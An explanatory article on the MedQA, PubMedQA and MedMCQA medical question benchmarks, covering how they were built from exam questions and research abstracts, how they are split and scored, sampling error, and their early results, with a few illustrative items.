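# The MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA medical question benchmarks: design and saturation

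## What a medical question benchmark is and how it is scored

MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA are public collections of medical questions with recorded answers, released between 2019 and 2022 to measure how accurately computer programs answer such questions. MedQA draws on medical licensing examinations, MedMCQA on Indian entrance examinations for postgraduate medical training, and PubMedQA on the abstracts of research articles. All three are still in use, and *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included them in a comparison of 61 models. Within a few years of their release, the best models' scores rose from not far above guessing to close to those quoted for human experts. Much of the argument since has been about what such scores mean.

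These programs are language models, which have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing is likely to continue. A user supplies a question or instruction, called the prompt, and the model builds its answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Because every model is given the same tasks, researchers can compare models from different developers and years.

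### Items and answer keys

One benchmark question, with its options and its recorded answer, is an item. The stem is the text that sets out the problem. The options are the answers on offer, and the answer key is the one that the makers of the dataset recorded as correct. An invented example:

> Stem: A 24-year-old woman reports three months of tiredness and heavy menstrual bleeding. Her red blood cells are small and pale, and her serum ferritin is low. Which deficiency best explains these findings?
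>
> Options: A. Vitamin B12. B. Folate. C. Iron. D. Vitamin C.
>
> Answer key: C.

Questions differ a good deal between benchmarks. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) reports that stems in the English part of MedQA average about 117 words and word-pieces. A stem typically gives a patient's age, history, examination and laboratory results before asking for a diagnosis or a next step. MedMCQA stems average about 13 words and word-pieces, and many test a single fact. One example in *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) asks only which of four drugs is a selective COX-2 inhibitor (the answer is celecoxib).

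*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) pairs a research question with the abstract of the article that investigated it, minus the conclusion, and asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe" instead of a lettered option. One item asks whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation afterwards, and the abstract gives the rates in the two groups of patients. PubMedQA therefore tests whether a model can interpret the evidence it is given. MedQA and MedMCQA items come with no such text, so the model has to supply the medical knowledge itself.

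To mark a response, a grading program has to find the chosen option in the model's text and compare it with the answer key. In Warner and colleagues' early runs, the grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. Even GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a short answer. Their final grader accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both, and ignores capitalization, punctuation and spacing. Smaller models and models with extra medical training departed from the requested format most often, so a stricter grader would lower their scores the most.

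### Splits and ways of testing

A dataset usually has three parts. Developers adjust a model on the training items, compare versions of it on the development (or validation) items, and run the chosen version on the test items to get the score they publish. The test items are kept separate because someone who tries twenty prompts on them and reports the best result has partly fitted the prompt to those items, so the score will overstate performance on new ones. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, lists tuning and reporting on the same data among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities.

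The English part of MedQA has 10,178 training, 1,272 development and 1,273 test items. MedMCQA has 182,822 training, 4,183 development and 6,150 test items. PubMedQA has 500 test items and another 500 that rotate between training and development. Many later reports, including that of Warner and colleagues, score models on MedMCQA's development items instead of its test items. The best model that Pal and colleagues tried got 47% of the test items right and 43% of the development items, so a gap between one model's test score and another's development score may have nothing to do with the models.

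Testers also differ in how much help they give a model. The older method is fine-tuning, in which developers continue a model's training on the benchmark's own training items. Pal and colleagues did this with several small models. They joined each stem to each of its four options, had the model score each pair, and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. After five passes through the training items, they kept the version that did best on the development items and ran it on the test items.

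Larger models can attempt the questions without this step. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, compared the main alternatives on all three benchmarks:

- In zero-shot testing the prompt contains the item and an instruction to answer, with no solved examples.
- In few-shot testing the prompt opens with a handful of solved items, often five, and the model itself stays unchanged.
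- With chain-of-thought, the model writes out step-by-step reasoning before it answers. Liévin and colleagues prompted this with the phrase "Let's think step by step" and then used a second prompt to extract the letter. Newer reasoning models produce such chains unasked.
- With retrieval, a search program finds passages that seem relevant, in this case from Wikipedia, and places them in the prompt beside the question.

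Testers can combine these. They can also sample many answers to the same item and take the most common one, which is called majority vote or self-consistency. Liévin and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per item.

The testing method can change a model's score by more than the gap between rival models. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, scored 73.2% on PubMedQA when Liévin and colleagues asked for the answer directly, and averaged 59.9% across five step-by-step prompts. On MedQA the same change made almost no difference (46.0% against 46.1%). Retrieval raised the model's MedMCQA score from 44.0% to 46.7%. These figures come from an early model and are weak evidence of how current models respond to the same prompts, but they are a good reason to check how a score was obtained before comparing it with another.

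### Accuracy, guessing and macro-F1

The main metric for all three benchmarks is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. A model that matches the key on 1,146 of MedQA's 1,273 test items has an accuracy of 90%.

A program can score well above zero without any medical knowledge. Picking answers at random gives an accuracy of about 25% on MedQA and MedMCQA, which have four options per question, and about 33% on PubMedQA, which has three. This is the chance level. A program that ignores the question and always gives the most common correct answer scores what is called the majority baseline. On MedQA this is barely better than chance, because the correct answers are spread almost evenly over the letters. Among the English development items, B is correct 27.1% of the time and A, the least common, 22.5%. On PubMedQA the correct answer is "yes" for 55.2% of the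 items, "no" for 33.8% and "maybe" for 11.0%, so a program that always answers "yes" scores 55.2%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore well above guessing on MedQA but a poor result on PubMedQA.

For this reason Jin and colleagues report a second figure for PubMedQA, macro-F1, which gives the rare answers as much weight as the common one. It starts from two quantities for each possible answer. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" responses that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "yes" items that the model found. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

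F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 values for "yes", "no" and "maybe". A program that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.552 and a recall of 1 on "yes", which gives an F1 of 0.711. It never answers "no" or "maybe", so its F1 for each is 0. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.237, or 23.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, while its accuracy is 55.2%.

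Macro-F1 can also reveal that a model never recognises an uncertain finding, which accuracy alone can hide. Suppose a model gets every "yes" and "no" item right but answers "yes" to every "maybe" item. Its accuracy would be 89%, well above the 78.0% that a single human annotator achieved, but its macro-F1 would be about 64, well below the annotator's 72.2.

### Sampling error

A test set contains a limited number of questions, and a different selection of equally hard ones would have produced a somewhat different score. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Most readers care about generalized accuracy, which, unlike benchmark accuracy, needs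 an allowance for chance in which questions were selected.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard way to calculate that allowance. He treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool of questions. If a model has accuracy p (written as a fraction) on n items, the standard error of that accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Over many repeated draws of questions, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true accuracy.

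For a score of 78% on PubMedQA's 500 test items, the standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or 0.0185. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74.4% to 81.6%. For a score of 95% on MedQA's 1,273 test items, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273), or 0.0061, and the margin is about 1.2 points. The second margin is smaller because MedQA has more test items and because p(1 − p), where p is the score as a proportion, shrinks as the score nears 100%. Halving the margin at a given score takes four times as many items.

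Comparing two models takes more care because both scores carry error. Suppose one model scores 78% on PubMedQA and another 82%. Using the overall scores alone, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so a 4-point lead could easily be luck. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and a paired comparison removes that shared variation. If the correlation between the two models' item scores were 0.5, the margin would fall to about 3.5 points and the same lead would count as a real difference. This method requires both models' results on every item, which a table of overall scores does not provide. When the strongest models on a benchmark all score within such a margin of one another, the benchmark no longer ranks them, which is one of the conditions that evaluators call saturation.

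Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks and found its intervals too narrow for small sets. With 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a perfect score an absurd margin of zero. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which corrects for small samples. The correction is slight at the sizes discussed here, shifting the ends of the interval by about 0.2 points for a score of 78% on 500 items.

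A more serious limit is that the margin of error covers only chance. It does not account for wrong answer keys or a model's earlier exposure to the questions, either of which can shift a score by an amount the formula cannot measure.

### The examinations and PubMed

Doctors take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to qualify for a US medical licence. It has three parts, called Steps, and MedQA pools questions from all of them. MedQA also has two Chinese-language parts, from examinations in mainland China and Taiwan, but in most model reports "MedQA" means only the English part, MedQA-USMLE.

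AIIMS PG and NEET PG (National Eligibility cum Entrance Test) are Indian entrance examinations for postgraduate medical courses, open to candidates with a bachelor's degree in medicine and surgery. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences ran AIIMS PG, and the National Board of Examinations runs NEET PG.

PubMed is a search engine for biomedical literature that gives references and abstracts, but often not full articles. Yan, Niu and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Model Benchmarks in Medical Tasks* that it covers more than 37 million articles.

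The MedMCQA sizes in the table come from the statistics table in the MedMCQA paper. Another passage in the paper swaps the development and test figures.

| Benchmark | Year | Source of the questions | Answer format | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 2019 | Research abstracts in PubMed | Yes, no or maybe | 500 |
| MedQA-USMLE | 2020 | USMLE questions, real and practice | Four options | 1,273 |
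| MedMCQA | 2022 | AIIMS PG and NEET PG questions, real and practice | Four options | 6,150 (many reports use the 4,183 development items) |

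## How MedQA and MedMCQA were built from examination questions

MedQA and MedMCQA consist of existing questions gathered from websites, books and examination papers, then cleaned and divided into splits. Several choices made in this process still affect what a score on either benchmark means.

### Where the MedQA questions came from

Jin and colleagues collected 61,097 questions: 12,723 in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese from mainland China, and 14,123 in traditional Chinese from Taiwan. They describe the collection as a mix of real examinations and mock tests, all freely accessible online.

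MedQA's Taiwan questions came from papers on the official examination website, which were downloaded as PDFs and converted to text with character-recognition software. The English and mainland Chinese questions were scraped from question-bank websites. The English ones came from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three sites that help students prepare for the USMLE, so they are examination-style questions, not released USMLE papers. The sites imitate the real examination, so for many purposes the difference is small. But a pass mark or a candidate's average from the real USMLE does not automatically apply to practice questions, which may be harder or easier.

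Two of the three web addresses that the paper lists lead to pages for Step 1, the part of the USMLE that concentrates on the sciences behind medicine. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, sampled 1,000 of the English-format training items and found that 55.2% were labelled Step 1 and 44.8% were labelled Steps 2 and 3.

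### A random split and a missing option

After removing duplicates, Jin and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the questions to training, 10% to development and 10% to the test set. A random split puts questions from the same website, often about the same disease, in both the training and test sets. A model fine-tuned on the training questions may therefore be tested on very similar ones, written in the same style by the same writers. Jin and colleagues report no check for near-copies. Models that aren't fine-tuned on the training set don't get this advantage, although their general training data may have included the same public websites.

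The team also shuffled the answer options in the English and mainland Chinese parts and deleted one wrong option from each question at random, leaving one right answer and three wrong ones. They did this to comply with fair use, the US doctrine that permits limited reuse of copyrighted work.

The deletion makes the questions easier. For someone guessing blindly among five options, the chance of success rises from 20% to 25%. It rises by more for someone with partial knowledge. Take a test-taker who has ruled out three of the five options and cannot decide between the right answer and one tempting wrong one. On the original question the chance of success is 50%. The random deletion removes the tempting option one time in four, so the expected accuracy becomes

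(3/4 × 50%) + (1/4 × 100%) = 62.5%

How much this adds to a total score depends on how often a test-taker is in that position. Either way, a percentage on the four-option version can't be compared directly with a student's percentage on the original questions.

MedQA circulates in four-option and five-option versions. Its GitHub download page, *Code and data for MedQA*, offers the question bank and a separate "4_options" version, and notes that the published results used four options. Several examples printed in the MedQA paper have five. *Enhancing Retrieval Augmentation via Adversarial Collaboration* (2025) describes its 1,273 test items as a mixture of four-choice and five-choice questions. For *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), the researchers confirmed that every item had exactly four options before running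 any experiments. Two "MedQA" scores may therefore come from tests of different difficulty, even when the number of items is the same.

### Eighteen textbooks

MedQA began as a test of open-domain question answering, in which a program receives a question and has to search a large library and read the passages that help answer it. For the English questions, Jin and colleagues took 18 medical textbooks that students widely use to prepare for the USMLE and divided them into 231,581 paragraphs. They used 33 official textbooks for the mainland Chinese questions. For the Taiwanese questions, they used the English textbooks, because medical students in Taiwan study from the same ones.

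To check whether the books contained the answers, the team drew 100 development questions from each part and asked two experts with medical degrees how many the books could answer. The experts counted 88 for the English part, 87 for Taiwan and 100 for mainland China. With only 100 questions, the English figure is uncertain by several points (the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 80% to 93%). If the figure is accurate, a program that read the 18 books perfectly but knew nothing else would score about 91%, answering 88% from the books and guessing a quarter of the remaining 12% correctly.

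That limit does not apply to current models, which can draw on knowledge from their training text. Most tests now give models no access to the library. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), for instance, tested 28 models and configurations "closed-book", with nothing to consult. The same 1,273 questions, which measured search and reading in 2020, now mostly measure what a model already knows and can work out.

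### What an English item asks

In another sample of 100 English development questions, Jin and colleagues found that 98 described a patient and only 2 asked for a single fact. In the Chinese-language parts, 75 questions per hundred for mainland China and 69 for Taiwan asked for a single fact. The difference reflects the examinations, since the USMLE is meant to test whether a doctor can apply knowledge to a patient, and the preparation sites copy its format. After describing the case, a question asks for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment, the next test, the mechanism of the illness or its probable outcome.

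One of the paper's examples describes a 27-year-old man who has had painful urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but recently had unprotected sex with someone else while travelling. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no sores or rash. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from those cells, but a urine culture is negative. The question asks for the most likely cause, and the options are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

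A doctor might reason as follows:

1. White blood cells in the urine point to inflammation somewhere in the urinary tract.
2. The negative culture argues against the usual bacteria behind urinary infections, which grow readily in the laboratory. Chlamydia does not grow in a routine culture.
3. The unprotected sex makes a sexually transmitted infection likely, and without a sore or rash there is little to suggest syphilis.
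4. The diabetes and the mother's arthritis are distractions. The arthritis could tempt a reader towards lupus, which is also an autoimmune disease.

The answer is chlamydia. According to the supporting passage, from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, at least a third of men with a chlamydial infection of the urethra show no evident signs of urethritis, but they generally have white cells in the urine and a positive esterase test. The passage shares only a few terms with the long description of the patient.

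A second example adds another step. A 57-year-old man has had weakness in his right arm and leg for two months. His forearm muscles have wasted and the reflexes in that arm are weak, while his leg is stiff and shows an abnormal reflex called the Babinski sign. The wasting and weak reflexes suggest damage to the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles, and the stiffness and Babinski sign suggest damage to those that run down from the brain. Together they point to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys both kinds of nerve cell.

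But ALS is not among the options. The question asks what is associated with the cause of the symptoms, and the options are two variants of immune-system genes, mutations in the genes SOD1 and SMN1, and a viral infection. The test-taker has to diagnose ALS and also know that SOD1 mutations cause some inherited cases of it. SMN1 is a good wrong option because mutations in it cause a different disease of the motor nerves.

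### The first MedQA results

Jin and colleagues began with two methods that need no training. The simpler one measures how strongly the words of the question and the words of an option go together in the textbooks. For two words or short phrases x and y, it uses pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) and p(y) are the frequencies of the two phrases, and p(x, y) is how often both occur within ten words of each other. (The paper prints the fraction upside down.) The value is positive when the phrases occur together more often than they would by chance. For each option, the program averages this value over all pairs of a phrase from the question and a phrase from the option. It then picks the option with the highest average.

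The other untrained method is a search engine. It searches the textbooks for the question combined with each option, then picks the option with the best match.

The remaining programs were neural networks. Each took the question, one option and the passages found by the search engine, and estimated how likely that option was to be right. Most were based on BERT, a 2018 Google language model that processes text but does not generate it. These had been trained on large amounts of general or biomedical text before the team fine-tuned them on the MedQA training items. One smaller network, MAX-OUT, did not have this earlier training. The table gives accuracy on the test items, in per cent.

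| Method | English | Taiwan | Mainland China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Word association (PMI) | 31.1 | 31.1 | 36.9 |
| Best search program | 36.1 | 34.8 | 37.8 |
| MAX-OUT | 28.6 | 27.8 | 50.9 |
| Best pre-trained model | 36.7 | 42.0 | 70.1 |

The paper's introduction swaps the last two figures, giving 42.0% for mainland China and 70.1% for Taiwan. The abstract and results tables both match the order given here.

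On the English questions the best model was BioBERT-Large, a version of BERT with further training on PubMed text. It beat the search program by 0.6 points, or about 8 questions out of 1,273, which is less than the sampling margin of about 2.6 points on each score. At that stage, a pre-trained language model had no measurable advantage over matching words. The paper gives no human score because examinees' results vary so much, and the 87% that people now quote for experts comes from elsewhere.

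Jin and colleagues mainly blame the search step. Two doctors read the top 25 paragraphs the search engine returned for each of 100 English development questions. The paragraphs held all the evidence needed for 24 questions, part of it for 8, and none for 68. On the mainland Chinese questions, the search returned nothing useful only 4 times in 100.

Even when the English search found useful text, that text tended to be far down the list of results. Among the 32 questions with full or partial evidence, the first paragraph never contained it. The evidence appeared in the top five paragraphs for 10 questions and in the top ten for 18. The BERT-type models could take in at most 512 words and word-pieces at once, including the question, which leaves room for perhaps seven paragraphs of average length. They must therefore have answered a large majority of the questions without any relevant paragraph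 in their input.

The search engine did well when a case contained distinctive terms and asked only for a diagnosis. For example, it identified migraine in a young woman with recurrent headaches on alternating sides that worsened with noise and bright light. It did badly when the symptoms were common, and failed when the question required a step beyond the diagnosis or when most of the text was about something else. One item describes a mother with poorly controlled diabetes at length, and only at the end mentions her newborn son, who becomes jittery and then lethargic. The question is about the baby, whose insulin-producing cells have multiplied in response to the mother's high blood sugar, but the search returned passages on managing diabetes in pregnancy.

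This is good evidence that search was failing, but weaker evidence that it was the main reason for the low scores. The team did not report how the models performed with passages that doctors had chosen, which would have separated bad searching from bad reading. The comparison with mainland China is also imperfect, because those questions mostly tested single facts, their textbooks covered everything in the sample, and the models had 27,400 training items, against 10,178 in English.

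### What went into MedMCQA

Pal and colleagues built MedMCQA to be larger and cover more subjects. It has 193,155 questions in 21 subjects, from anatomy to psychiatry, and about 2,400 narrower topics. (The abstract has "more than 194k", but the three splits add up to 193,155.) Many of the questions came from mock tests and online test series by medical professionals, which the team gathered from open websites and books. The rest came from past papers of the two Indian entrance examinations, AIIMS PG and NEET PG.

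The MedMCQA paper compares its dataset with a "MedQA" of 270,000 questions that is not publicly available. This is an earlier Chinese collection by Zhang and colleagues, from 2018, and is unrelated to the 12,723 English questions now called MedQA.

The cleaning was more elaborate than MedQA's. The team:

- dropped questions that did not have exactly four options, or that had no best answer;
- dropped questions that depended on an image or a table;
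- dropped questions containing any word on a hand-made list, which included "equation", "graph", "map" and "India";
- repaired stray formatting, and ran the questions, options and explanations through the proofreading program Grammarly under human supervision;
- removed duplicates.

The stated purpose was to keep only questions that a reader can answer from the text, which explains "graph" and "map". The paper gives no reason for "India", but it was probably meant to remove questions about national health programmes and statistics. The MedQA paper describes no such filter for images, and Warner and colleagues found a MedQA question that refers to a photograph of a patient's nails, which the dataset does not include.

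Some stray text remained after cleaning. One MedMCQA question displayed on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, reads "Scrub typhus is transmitted by: September 2004", with the date of an old examination left at the end. Neither team reports having doctors check the answer keys, so mistakes in the source material could pass into the benchmarks.

MedMCQA items also include a written explanation of the answer, whereas MedQA records only the correct option. These explanations average 67.5 tokens (words and word-pieces) in the training set, and developers can use them to teach a model to give reasons.

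### Splitting by examination

Pal and colleagues split MedMCQA by source. The training set comes from mock tests and online series, the development set from NEET PG, and the test set from AIIMS PG. They did this because exams tend to repeat their own questions, or question patterns, from time to time. A random split would put those repeats in both the training and test sets, and a model could score well by remembering them.

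As a further precaution, they compared every pair of questions by Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They excluded questions from the development and test sets when the similarity to another question was above 0.9. The paper gives no formula for similarity, but the usual one is

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

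For an 80-character question, a similarity above 0.9 means fewer than 8 edits, so the rule catches copies with a changed word or a spelling mistake. It does not catch questions that test the same fact in different words, such as "Scrub typhus is transmitted by" and "Which vector spreads scrub typhus?", because too many characters differ.

Considerable overlap in content remains. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, filtered the training set down to 134,416 questions and found that 64.5% of them shared their correct answer, word for word, with at least one other. He then tested a program that ignores the question and picks the option that was most often correct in training. It got 28.1% of the development items right, compared with 25.0% for guessing. The advantage is real but small, so familiar answers alone cannot explain a high score.

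The downloadable version of MedMCQA has 4,183 validation and 6,150 test examples, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for MedMCQA*. These counts match the paper's table of statistics, but a passage in the paper swaps them.

Pal and colleagues drew the doubtful conclusion that the AIIMS questions in the test set are more complex than the NEET questions in the development set, reasoning that they are longer and use a larger vocabulary. Their own table shows that the AIIMS questions are shorter, averaging 9.9 words and word-pieces against 14.1 for the NEET questions. The AIIMS vocabulary is 4% larger, but there are 47% more AIIMS questions, and a larger collection of text normally contains more distinct words. The best model also did better on the AIIMS questions.

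The mix of subjects also differs between the splits. Dental questions make up 5.1% of Mantha's filtered training set and 29.4% of his filtered development set. Khanmohammadi and colleagues count 19.6% in the test set. A model that is weak in dentistry therefore loses more points on the development set than on the test set. The best of Pal and colleagues' models scored 36% on the dental development questions and 43% on the whole development set. If the development set had the same share of dental questions as the test set, the model would have scored about 44% overall. The difference in dental questions therefore accounts for roughly one point of the four-point gap between its development and test scores.

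### The first MedMCQA results

Pal and colleagues tested four models of similar size that had been pretrained on different text. They tested each model on the questions alone, then with a passage from Wikipedia, then with a passage from PubMed. The table gives the results for the weakest and strongest models, in per cent.

| Model and split | No passage | Wikipedia | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (general text), test | 33 | 33 | 37 |
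| BERT, development | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| PubMedBERT (biomedical text only), test | 41 | 42 | 47 |
| PubMedBERT, development | 40 | 41 | 43 |

They concluded that answering the questions requires specialised knowledge, both in the model and in the library it searches. The results on both splits support this for the model. The evidence for a specialised library is weaker, because PubMed passages added 4 to 6 points on the test items for all four models but only 0 to 3 on the development items.

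The best score, 47%, was far below the 90% that the paper gives for the strongest human candidates. The team read about 100 of PubMedBERT's wrong answers and found that many were to questions on diagnosis or treatment that need information from several passages. In others, the search had supplied an unhelpful passage. The model was also poor at arithmetic. One question gives a mean glucose level of 86 in a normally distributed sample and asks what percentage of people are above 86. The model chose 34, but the answer is 50 because a normal distribution is symmetrical about its mean. At least one of the missed questions printed in the paper was itself faulty, with the same drug listed as three of its four options.

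A model's score on a single subject can rest on very few questions. PubMedBERT scored highest in psychiatry on the test set, at 67%, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues counted only six psychiatry questions among the 6,150, so it got four right.

### The hidden test key

Anyone can download the MedMCQA test questions, but the public file has no answer key. This prevents people from training models on the answers, but it also prevents researchers from scoring a model on the test set themselves, so most use the development set instead. For example, *MedLLM* (2026), which describes a small medical model, reports results on the 4,183 development questions and cites the missing key as the reason. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, also uses the development set by default.

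Pal and colleagues meant the MedMCQA development set, whose answers are public, for choosing between versions of a model, but people now publish final scores on it. A developer who tunes on it, as originally intended, has no independent score left to report.

Mantha avoided this by setting aside 4,000 training questions for tuning and using the development items only for evaluation. The 4,000 questions came from the mock tests and were an imperfect substitute, since improvements on them were about 1.7 to 2 times as large as improvements on the NEET PG questions.

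Researchers also differ in how much of the development set they use. Mantha kept 3,842 questions after removing duplicates and any question with an option such as "all of the above", which his method could not handle. *The Order Effect* (2025), a study of how input order affects models, used only the 2,816 questions labelled "single", so that each had exactly one correct answer. Mariya (2026) made the same selection in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*.

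That filter discards a third of the questions, and the reason is weak. According to the Hugging Face card, "multi" means that each option combines several sub-options, but the answer field holds one letter whether or not a question has that label. The label also doesn't always fit that definition. One "multi" question on the platform asks which of four patterns is not an abnormal sign in an examination of the cervix, and it lists each pattern as a separate option and records one answer.

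The selection also unintentionally skewed the positions of the correct answers. Among the 2,816 questions, Mariya found that the correct answer is A in 33.7% of cases and D in only 18.3%. A program that always answers A would score 33.7%, almost nine points above random guessing, so a weak model biased toward the first option could appear to have some medical knowledge.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues list all 6,150 test questions in their evaluation and say they took the correct letter from the dataset's answer field. Other researchers report that the public test file contains no usable answers, so it is unclear what the responses were scored against.

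### A long case against a single fact

A typical English MedQA item requires the test-taker to pick the relevant findings out of a long description, infer what is wrong, and often use the diagnosis to work out a treatment or a mechanism. A typical MedMCQA item instead names its subject directly. In one, the test-taker must identify the nerve involved in meralgia paraesthetica, a condition that causes numbness and burning in the outer thigh. A student who has learned that it is the lateral cutaneous nerve of the thigh can answer at once, but the question offers little help to one who has not.

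MedQA's Chinese-language parts contain both single-fact questions and patient cases, so the two kinds can be compared using the same books and search engine. In the mainland Chinese sample, the search found complete evidence for 82.7% of single-fact questions and 52.0% of patient cases. In the Taiwanese sample, the figures were 63.4% and 52.6%. The samples are small (about 25 to 30 cases in each), and the Taiwanese gap could be chance, but in both samples the search did better on single-fact questions, which are easier to look up because they name what they are about.

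A wrong answer is easier to interpret on MedMCQA than on MedQA. Unless the question is faulty, a wrong answer on MedMCQA usually means that the model lacks a particular fact or cannot retrieve it. On MedQA, the model may have known every relevant fact but combined them incorrectly, and the chosen letter does not show whether the error was in knowledge or reasoning.

Both datasets have exceptions to this contrast. MedMCQA includes some short cases, such as one about choosing a drug (diazepam) for a ten-year-old who has been having seizures for 50 minutes. About a fifth of its questions are negative, asking which option is false or does not belong, so a test-taker has to judge several statements instead of recognising one. Some MedQA cases lead to a fact that MedMCQA might have asked for in a single line. For the man with ALS, that fact is which gene is associated with the inherited form of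 the disease.

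## How PubMedQA was built from research abstracts

The questions in PubMedQA are titles that medical researchers gave their own papers, whereas examiners and test-preparation companies wrote the questions in MedQA and MedMCQA. Qiao Jin and colleagues (Di Jin led the MedQA team) found about 760,000 PubMed articles with a question for a title. About 120,000 of these also have a structured abstract, which describes the study under headings such as objective, methods, results and conclusion. The conclusion normally answers the title question.

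PubMedQA turns a research abstract into a reading test by removing its conclusion. The title becomes the question, the remaining text (about 240 words on average) becomes the context, and the hidden conclusion indicates the correct answer. A model could also write the full conclusion, but researchers phrase their conclusions so differently that the team expected this to be extremely hard. The team chose "yes", "no" and "maybe" as answers because one of those words can answer more than half of the question titles.

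In PubMedQA, the same people wrote the question and the text, and they wrote the text to answer the question, so the context should always be relevant. In many other reading datasets, paid workers read a passage and then make up questions about it.

### From title to label

The statin item comes from *Do Preoperative Statins Reduce Atrial Fibrillation after Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting?* by Sakamoto, Watanabe and Satou (2011). Statins are drugs that lower cholesterol. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often follows heart surgery, and bypass grafting is an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries of the heart. A reader of the item would go through these steps:

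1. The title asks whether patients who take statins before the operation get less atrial fibrillation after it.
2. The methods describe 221 patients who had the operation at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. After excluding 18 of them, the researchers compared 77 who had been on statins with 126 who had not.
3. The results give atrial fibrillation rates of 16% with statins and 33% without, with p = 0.005. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance if the two groups had the same underlying risk.
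4. The results also report an analysis of several factors together. The odds of atrial fibrillation were about a third as high with statins (odds ratio 0.327), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.107 to 0.998. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so this result only just reaches significance.

All the evidence supports "yes", which is also the label. The abstract's hidden conclusion is that "preoperative statin therapy seems to reduce AF development after CABG".

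Jin and colleagues examined what kind of reading 200 of the labelled items require. In 57.5% of them, as in the statin item, the reader has to compare groups of patients. Most of the others involve interpreting figures for a single group or its subgroups. Numbers appear in 96.5% of the contexts, and the team counts all of these items as requiring reasoning about quantities. However, 75.5% of the contexts also describe in words what the numbers mean. The statin abstract describes the rate as "significantly lower" in the statin group, so a reader who matches that phrase to "reduce" in the title can answer without looking at a percentage. Only 21.0% of the contexts give numbers with no such description.

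### Two annotators, one of whom saw the conclusion

Two candidates for a medical degree labelled the items, as follows:

1. They drew an article at random and discarded it if "yes", "no" or "maybe" could not answer its title.
2. One annotator read the question, the context and the conclusion, and chose a label.
3. The other read only the question and the context, and chose a label.
4. If the two labels matched, that became the answer key. If they differed, the annotators discussed the item until they agreed on one.
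5. If they could not agree, they dropped the item.

The first step removed 1,091 of the 2,173 titles, leaving 1,082 questions. One removed title asks whether a type of student placement is "productive or futile", which is a choice between two alternatives rather than a yes-or-no question. The finished set has 1,000 questions, so if these counts cover the whole process, the annotators dropped at most 82 because they could not agree on an answer. Dropping them makes the answer key more reliable but also removes some of the abstracts that are hardest to interpret, so the benchmark is probably a little easier than a random selection of such papers.

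When the two annotators disagreed, the one who had seen the researchers' conclusion could point to it, so the agreed label probably followed the conclusion most of the time. The procedure cannot catch mistakes that both annotators made, which the team thought might affect as few as 1% of items. The 78.0% that people now quote as the human score comes from the answers of the annotator who had not seen the conclusion.

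### What counts as "yes", "no" or "maybe"

Almost any medical question could have the answer "maybe", since a treatment that works usually fails for some patients. The task would then be trivial, so Jin and colleagues tied the labels to the results of the particular study:

- "Yes" means that the study's experiments and results indicate it. For a question about whether patients benefit from a drug, a significant difference in an outcome between the treated and untreated groups is enough.
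- "No" applies to the same kind of question when there is no significant difference.
- "Maybe" applies when the paper describes some conditions in which the answer is yes and others in which it is no. It also applies when the title asks about several things at once and the answer is yes for only some of them.

If a paper's title asks whether diseases A, B and C all respond to a drug, and one of them does not, the strictly logical answer is "no". The team labelled such cases "maybe" to represent uncertainty in the dataset. "Maybe" covers only mixed findings, so a small, weak study with one clear result still gets "yes" or "no".

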